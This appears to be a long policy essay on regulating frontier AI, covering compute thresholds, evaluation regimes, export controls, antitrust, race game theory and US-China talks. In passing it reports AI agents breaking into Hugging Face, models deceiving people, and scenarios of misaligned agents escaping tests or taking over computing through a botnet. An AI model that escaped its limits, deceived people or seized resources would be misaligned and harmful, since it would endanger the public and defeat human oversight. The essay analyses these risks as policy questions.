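Training runs keep getting larger, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle many models or raise the threshold over time.

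Raising it makes another problem worse, because developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models from different years on one scale by combining the results of many tests, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes C₀ operations today and that efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the same ability takes:

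C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when a law passed takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. It falls below the EU's lower threshold after about 15 months, which is surprisingly little extra time. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, that would take about 25 months. An older projection by the think tank CNAS, which included cheaper hardware, was that the cost of any given capability would fall a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

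This arithmetic probably exaggerates how quickly a small group could catch up, since many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. Part of the gain a big laboratory measures may disappear when somebody tries to repeat it with a hundredth of the compute.

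Even so, most models from at least one leading company already fall below the American threshold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the totals reportedly include post-training. Another user replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because the disclosure covered only "most" of the models.

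Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish argued that using only a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute would miss some highly capable models, including some that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish said an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had already fallen outside regulation for this reason, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10²⁵ to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do. Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so legislators had to rely on outside estimates, which were too high for Anthropic.

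The FRONTIER Act tells officials to consider advances in efficiency when they review the threshold every two years, but it only lets them raise it. If officials found that efficient models below the threshold had become dangerous, they would have to ask Congress for a new law to lower it.

Kumar and Manning also examined a relative threshold, which covers every model whose training run is within a factor of ten of the largest so far. It would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year, which suits a small agency. But a model would drop out of the rules once somebody trained a much larger one, even though the older model would be no less dangerous.

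### Ability that training compute does not measure

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability without repeating the computation that went into it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting Claude's abilities this way. The EU's rules count the compute a developer uses to generate training data, but a developer that copies a rival's model needs little compute of its own and cannot know how much the rival used.

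The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both count the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A developer therefore cannot stay under the compute threshold just by moving work from the main training run to a later stage.

The compute that people spend on using a model is harder to account for. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, shows that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute before stopping. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 200 billion parameters, a million tokens of reasoning would take 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, about one 45-millionth of the 1.8 × 10²⁵ in the earlier training example. A user can therefore get much more out of a model without coming near any threshold, even one that counted the compute spent on use.

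Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticized compute thresholds more broadly in "On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy" (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and that better data or fine-tuning often lets small models outperform much larger ones. She also argued that governments had not shown why danger should begin at the compute levels they chose. She proposed thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

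Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and add other measures, so the remaining disagreement is mostly over whether compute works well enough as a first filter. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a threshold of 10²⁶ no longer does. A threshold of 10²⁵ probably still works for the leading companies, but legislatures shouldn't expect it to last as long as an ordinary statute.

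### Other ways to define the target

A law could instead define the models it covers by their dangerous abilities. The June executive order does this for hacking, and Anthropic's framework suggests a capability threshold for later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train. But officials can test a model only after somebody has trained it, and by then someone could steal the weights or the company could be using the model internally. The score also depends on how much compute the tester allows, so a developer who wanted a low score could allow very little.

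OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure in November 2026. Pretraining loss records how badly a raw model predicts text, before any reinforcement learning. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Each company would commit not to cross a given limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but cautioned that the measure has drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could stop at the limit and still use that training to make its model more capable. The number also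 varies with the test text and with how a model divides text into tokens, so regulators would need a common test.

Rules based on company size can miss a company that spends heavily but has little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that a former OpenAI chief scientist co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. The FRONTIER Act's two upper tiers would not cover such a company, however much it spent, because each tier requires both revenue and spending. Anthropic's framework requires only one of the two. Exemptions may also help small companies less than legislators intend. Frazier notes that start-ups dispute the claim that the $500 million revenue tests free them from extra compliance work.

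Banning superintelligence comes closest to what many campaigners want, but it is the hardest rule to apply. Nobody can test whether an unfinished model will exceed human cognition across domains, and a company doesn't have to admit that this is its aim. The "precursor" abilities in the Sanders and Casar bill are easier to recognise, but current models can already deceive people and write much of the code used to build their successors. Depending on how strictly the bill is read, it could ban products now on sale or ban very little.

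The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty against superintelligence falls back on a compute limit and would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under that limit in about 31 months. This helps explain why the draft also restricts research into more efficient algorithms.

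*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting research rather than restricting finished models. Companies would log what their chips were doing and cap the share used to improve capabilities. In one illustration, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent. The cap would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute for their experiments. But somebody would have to decide which experiments count as improving capabilities, and work on making a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

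### Amodei's aviation model, step by step

In the June essay, Amodei proposed combining a compute threshold with compulsory tests and a government power to act on the results. He based this on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can carry passengers in them. Anthropic's framework adds the details and, in several places, gives legislators a choice.

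The developer must first test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It publishes the results when it releases a significantly more capable model, and it assesses its overall risk every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the company's most capable models reviews that assessment and publishes its own opinion. The evaluator could be a licensed private organisation or, ideally, a government agency.

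A company paying for its own review has a reason to choose a lenient evaluator. Anthropic's framework suggests that officials rate the evaluators and, in important cases, assign the best ones at random. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a government-run system could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs. It also criticises a different framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release, but a developer may release a model anyway if the agency misses its deadline. Such a rule has little force unless the agency has enough staff.

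The standard is vaguer than in aviation. An AI model fails if the developer or the evaluator finds that it poses "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with its safeguards on. Under American guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such a figure with tests of parts and decades of accident records, but no evaluator can yet support one for the risk of losing control of an AI model.

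The FRONTIER Act instead requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An extremely useful model could pass this test with a risk that no aviation authority would accept.

Under Anthropic's framework, a government agency could act if a company had not published the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk. It could fine the company, stop further releases until the problem was fixed, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. One suggested safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own judgement of the risk. That would make political favouritism harder, but an evaluator's mistake could leave officials unable to act.

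The framework offers two main routes for appeals. Legislators could require the agency to go to court before imposing any penalty, but allow it to issue temporary emergency orders that would lapse unless a judge upheld them. Or they could let the agency act first and the company seek a fast judicial review.

The framework resembles a product recall system more than aircraft certification. The agency would mostly review documents that companies publish when they release a model, and the framework doesn't clearly require each release to wait for approval. New models arrive about every ten weeks, so a risk report published every six months would often be out of date. The power to block covers deployment, so it would not stop a training run.

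The FRONTIER Act is stricter here. If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within 30. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it based on new findings. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but generally could not review a provisional one. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

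The word "imminent" may prove too narrow to cover a training run, since the danger may not be apparent until the run is over. The bill's ordinary auditing powers are also weaker than Trahan's aide had suggested to Transformer. The largest developers must respond to an auditor's recommendations within 14 days, but the bill leaves the question of when developers must follow them to later regulations.

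### Old powers and free speech

Without a new law, officials have to stretch old ones to cover AI, and American courts have become less willing to allow this. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Court also expects clear permission from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic importance.

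The export controls on Fable and Mythos rely on a broad reading of existing law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal theory plausible, because export law covers technology as well as goods and treats its release to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Model weights fit that definition best, but ordinary users never receive them, and it is much less clear that typing a question into a model counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

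Harvard Law Review was more doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, yet restricted foreigners of every nationality. Under the department's regulations, a release has to reveal the technology, but a Fable user sees only its replies. Commerce could answer that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities, but the same regulations do not treat giving a foreigner compiled software inside the United States as an export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

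Even if the order was lawful, the process was poor. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that talks moved towards a common technical framework for judging ways around a model's filters while the models were offline, so customers lost access before a standard was agreed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) warns that one-off private orders may be the government's only option unless it accepts broader safety rules.

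Free-speech law is another possible obstacle. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that encryption source code was protected speech and that the export licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publishing it. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its export rules. In 2001 another appeals court accepted in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* that code is speech, but allowed restrictions aimed at what the code does.

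Weights seem harder to defend as expression, since people don't read billions of numbers to learn their author's opinion. The law on outputs is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were protected speech. Legion Legaltech argues that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law largely exempts from control.

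A limit on training compute looks least vulnerable to these challenges, because it restricts an industrial process regardless of what the model might later produce. Rules that require approval before publication, or that list forbidden outputs, are more vulnerable to them.

### Antitrust law and joint slowdowns

Companies could try to agree to slow down without waiting for Congress, but American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output. A safety motive is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected this as a reason for suppressing competition.

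On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Public statements alone are weak evidence of a conspiracy, and companies are generally allowed to lobby the government together. The legal risk would be greater if rivals exchanged training plans or negotiated a common limit. Pachocki's plan, in which each company adopts its own loss limits independently, probably carries less risk.

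Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can tell companies it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, but customers could still sue. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor some voluntary agreements and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims.

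A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid most of this, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a bargain. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI systems improving themselves and a way to pace the frontier. Amodei still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

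### Moving abroad and publishing the weights

A national law can reach a country's own companies and citizens abroad more easily than it can reach models. An American developer that trained a model in a data centre in the Gulf would still have to obey American law, and an order under the FRONTIER Act would bind its affiliates too. A foreign company with no American business could train the same model in the same building and ignore the order. Restricting access to weights by nationality could also, Rozenshtein warns, exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

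Open weights are harder still to control, because no order can retrieve them. A FRONTIER Act order would cover modified versions of a model and even new models trained largely on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights would be free to keep using them, and could fine-tune away the filters at little cost. Export law is no better suited to the problem, because it generally exempts software that is already widely available.

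Officials would therefore have to act before publication, when a developer has the best case that the government is restraining speech. They could reduce the legal risk by requiring tests of every model above the threshold and blocking publication only after a specific dangerous finding. The EU comes fairly close to this, exempting open models from some duties unless the models pose systemic risk. Neither approach would help much with weights that a developer such as DeepSeek publishes from China. American officials might persuade a court to order American websites to remove their copies, but they could not stop people from downloading the model elsewhere.

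## Rivalry between companies and between states

Even a government that wrote a good rule for its own AI developers would still have to consider what foreign developers might do in the meantime. Politicians usually raise this concern as Mike Johnson did when he said that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China. Company leaders make a commercial version of the argument when they say they can't stop alone. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, helps show when the argument holds.

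### A race in which safety costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

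Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. Teams don't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

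s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, extra teams and extra enmity both make the winner less careful.

The paper also works out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everybody's. In that last case the most capable team always wins, and its level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

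| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Races between companies and between states become more dangerous when competitors know about each other's progress, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Anthropic had a related worry when it redacted METR's evidence in November.

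This is not an argument against inspection, because the knowledge in the model is about rivals' capabilities, and the teams have no agreement to check. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams away from a dangerous equilibrium, but note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust these require. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which some companies dispute.

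### When waiting is the best reply to waiting

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. Carlsmith thinks this description may make the situation look harder than it is. In his example, a country expects a 50 per cent chance of human extinction if it alone rushes to build superintelligence, and a 60 per cent chance if only its rival does. If neither rushes, it expects an eventual risk of 10 per cent.

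Carlsmith does not put numbers on the outcomes that people survive, but simple ones show how the argument works. Let extinction be worth 0 to the country, a world it leads 1, and a world its rival leads *v*. A shared outcome is worth the average, (1 + *v*)/2. This *v* does the same job as 1 − *e* in the earlier model. If both countries rush, assume that each is equally likely to finish first. The country's expected payoffs are then:

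- rush alone: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- wait while the rival rushes: 0.4 × v
- both wait: 0.9 × (1 + v) ÷ 2 = 0.45 × (1 + v)
- both rush: (0.5 + 0.4v) ÷ 2 = 0.25 + 0.2v

For a country that thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as extinction (*v* = 0), the payoffs are:

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.45 | 0 |
| Rush | 0.50 | 0.25 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country scores higher by rushing, whatever the other does, so two such countries both rush and get 0.25 each, when they could have had 0.45 each if neither rushed.

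For a country that thinks a world led by its rival would be half as good as one it led itself (*v* = 0.5), they are:

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a deer together or a hare each on their own. Rushing is still the best reply to a rival who rushes, but waiting is now the best reply to one who waits, as long as 0.45 × (1 + *v*) exceeds 0.5, which requires *v* to be above about 0.11. A government could strongly dislike its rival and still meet that condition.

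Passing it is not enough, however, because no country wants to wait alone. With *v* at 0.5, a country should wait only if it thinks its rival is more than 46 per cent likely to wait. With *v* at 0.2, the threshold rises to 84 per cent. Two governments could both prefer mutual restraint and still race because neither was confident enough that the other would wait.

The result also depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. If mutual waiting cut the extinction risk only to 40 per cent, *v* would have to exceed about 0.67 before waiting became the best reply. The cooperative outcome is therefore hard to reach without a research programme that uses the time well.

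A rival that denies the risk changes the game more than a hostile one does. Suppose the rival believes that extinction is impossible and prefers its own lead to a shared outcome. It expects 1 from rushing alone and (1 + *v*)/2 from mutual waiting, so it rushes. It expects the same (1 + *v*)/2 if both rush, so it sees nothing to gain from an agreement to wait, and something to lose if waiting would delay the benefits. The country that believes in the danger must then either rush too or fall behind.

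Partial doubt has a similar effect. If a government thinks each of the three risks is a tenth of Carlsmith's figure, waiting is its best reply only when *v* is above about 0.92. So an American president who calls the danger a hoax, or a Chinese leader who privately dismisses *Qiushi*'s warning, may be a bigger obstacle to a joint slowdown than a leader who distrusts the other country but fears AI.

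Carlsmith warns that in a stag hunt, a government that assumes its rival will defect can cause the race it predicted. Carlsmith does not claim that the real game favours restraint, and leaders may be wrong about the risks or behave irrationally.

### Companies that slowed down alone

Companies face the same rivalry on a smaller scale, and in 2026 some of them tried slowing down without an agreement. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes like this were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions, and thought companies were still not using the extra time to put serious controls in place.

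In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry on 12 September to slow down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's could use a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, to take over much of the world's computing. He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits, with government support, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

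Amodei had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about how a dangerous one would behave. He now thought that even an extra year or two of alignment research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly backed him by that night. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies would be using more slowly, had dissented two days earlier.

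In November, Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining, the main training run, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

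The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause, estimated the effect of such measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave a median estimate of two to three days for the benefit of the six-week delay, but thought the model slightly underestimated it. The benefit is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

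| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later; of nearly all white-collar work, about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months later; 3.5–5 months |
| 15 per cent cap on the compute used to improve capabilities, from January 2027 | A rapid AI-driven acceleration arrives about a year later |

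The last estimate comes from Dean and Larsen, who belong to the same group. All of these figures depend on a model of how AI will speed up its own development, and Lifland stresses that the waiting-period estimates are highly uncertain. Still, the difference between two days and a year is large enough that sizable errors would not erase it. On this account, limiting the research itself slows AI most, but it is also the measure that would most hurt a company that adopted it alone.

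Anthropic had made much the same point in June. According to a summary of its report by Fudan University in Shanghai, a laboratory that stops while its competitors continue falls behind without achieving its safety aim. Anthropic loosely modelled its proposed joint pause on treaties on intermediate-range missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down". The November delay is some evidence against that view, though a company gives up fairly little by offering a delay of a few days.

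Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), which cites Reuters. One morning's trading proves little, but it suggests that a company can take a small precaution without investors punishing it.

Amodei thinks competition can reward caution, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". New recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and those companies become more interested in copying the practices. If so, precautions bring a company better staff as well as slowing it down, and the 2013 model's central assumption is partly wrong. This seems plausible for practices that demand little of a company. The White House accord of September recommended that the whole industry use outside evaluators, soon after Anthropic had committed to them. But recruits can hardly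 make up for months of lost research, and Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a leading company, which also speeds up the whole field by staying in front.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting Anthropic's Dario Amodei set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed the slowdown. A leader has reason to favor any arrangement that keeps everyone in their current position. This is a good reason for somebody other than the leader to choose the limits, though it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea.

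A national government can require competing companies in its country to do together what none would do alone, but no equivalent authority exists over states. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation because this kind of coordination is one of the ordinary purposes of a state.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December. AI became a formal subject at the Washington meeting, where Xi said its development should be "always under human control". Earlier in September, Trump had told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Both remarks appear in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

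The Washington summit produced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments announced the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

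Neither arrangement obliges a country to limit a training run, delay a release or let in an inspector. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, ruled out anything more ambitious, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

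The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the dialogue to do somewhat more. Before Shenzhen, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". If AI agents escaped from a Chinese company's test and broke into an American bank, American officials might mistake it for an attack by the Chinese state, and a quick explanation by telephone could prevent retaliation.

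Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Xi spoke of managing differences, and Trump told him that they would never have a problem while both were in charge (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

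In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said that the promise to involve humans covered "any military decisions" and then spoke only of major operations, so its scope is uncertain. Either version would be broader than the understanding Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the promise limits only how armed forces use AI and does not restrict what companies build. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

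### Whether China would reciprocate

Talks without obligations can still matter in a stag hunt, where each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If regular meetings made each government more confident that the other would wait, both might become confident enough to wait themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, the meetings would not change either government's choice. Even in a stag hunt, though, a country that plans to rush does better if its rival waits, getting 0.50 rather than 0.35 in the second payoff table. Either government would therefore have a reason to promise to wait even if it planned to rush, so such a promise is weak evidence of its intentions.

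Most of the evidence that China would accept a real limit is of this weak kind, including Xi's remark in Washington, the *Qiushi* essay and the planned safety standards. The Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called in November for cooperation to be the main theme of the relationship and for both sides to manage their differences, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). China gives up little through any of these steps, and none includes a statement that it would stop a project if the United States did.

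There is also no direct evidence that China would refuse mutual limits, because the United States has not offered to limit its own frontier developers in return. The Trump administration says openly that it wants to win the AI race, and Chinese officials may reasonably doubt American intentions as much as Americans doubt theirs. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

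China has some reason to accept a limit because it is behind, and the country that is behind gains more from calling off the race. Suppose that *v* is 0.5 for both countries and that the United States would finish first four times out of five if both rushed. If both waited instead, China's payoff would rise from 0.26 to 0.675, and America's from 0.44 to 0.675.

That calculation assumes that the two would share the result equally. If China expected a slowdown to preserve America's lead while chip controls kept it from catching up, waiting would look much worse to it. To make an offer that China found credible, the United States would probably have to specify what happens to that lead. This complicates Amodei's plan, which combines coordination with China and continued export controls. He may be right that the controls give Washington something to bargain with, but only if it is willing to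 give up some of them.

To test China's intentions, Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research, going as slowly as it could without losing. This would produce better evidence of China's intentions than another summit. But China could negotiate for months while catching up, so the plan depends on the United States noticing this in time.

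### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think that states could restrain each other without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if a state tried to build an AI that could dominate a rival great power, the rival would sabotage the project first. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

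A state could begin by spying on a rival's project, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres or their power supply, first with software and eventually with missiles. A government that expected this would have little reason to seek dominance. The paper argues that states already have the means and the motive for such attacks, and that they should make the stand-off more stable, for example by being clear about how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection.

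The payoff example shows why threatening sabotage is attractive. With *v* at 0, rushing alone is worth 0.50 and mutual waiting 0.45, so the temptation to rush is only 0.05. If sabotage has an even chance of stopping the project and returning both sides to waiting, the added loss it inflicts on the rusher only has to exceed 0.05 to remove the temptation. For a government that denies any risk of extinction, rushing alone is worth 1 and mutual waiting 0.5, so the added loss has to exceed 0.5. Deterrence can therefore work on a government that doesn't believe in the danger, while an appeal to shared survival cannot, but the threat has to be much harsher.

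The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several ways. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves a little at a time and no single update clearly crosses a line. The state making the threat therefore has to decide at what point to strike, and its rival has to guess where that point is. Peter Wildeford argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that governments would not see a rival's progress clearly enough and could not count on their attacks succeeding.

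Sabotage also tends to delay a project without ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. An AI developer with copies of its model weights and staff who remember its methods might recover faster.

A more serious objection is that the threat could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and either might treat a missile strike on its data centres as the start of a larger attack. Fear of sabotage would also encourage each side to bury its computers, scatter them or finish its AI system before the other noticed, all of which would make a later agreement harder to check.

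Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can fairly reply that these dangers exist with or without a strategy. Governments already spy on AI companies, and would have strong reasons to interfere if they thought a rival was about to win. But sabotage then describes a bad situation more than it offers a plan for improving it. Carlsmith mentions a more cooperative version, in which countries deliberately build data centres that are vulnerable to attack, so that each can enforce an agreement if it breaks down.

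### Falling behind, and who would be in charge

Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. People who share this fear give *v* a low value, perhaps because they expect a Chinese victory to mean permanent dictatorship. The fear is reasonable, but it justifies racing only if racing is likely to produce a better result. In Carlsmith's example, a country that wins the race still has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everyone.

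The size of a country's lead also limits how long it can wait alone. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but he thinks it would take an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, the United States could not safely wait that long without a larger lead or some Chinese restraint. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would make an international deal even more necessary.

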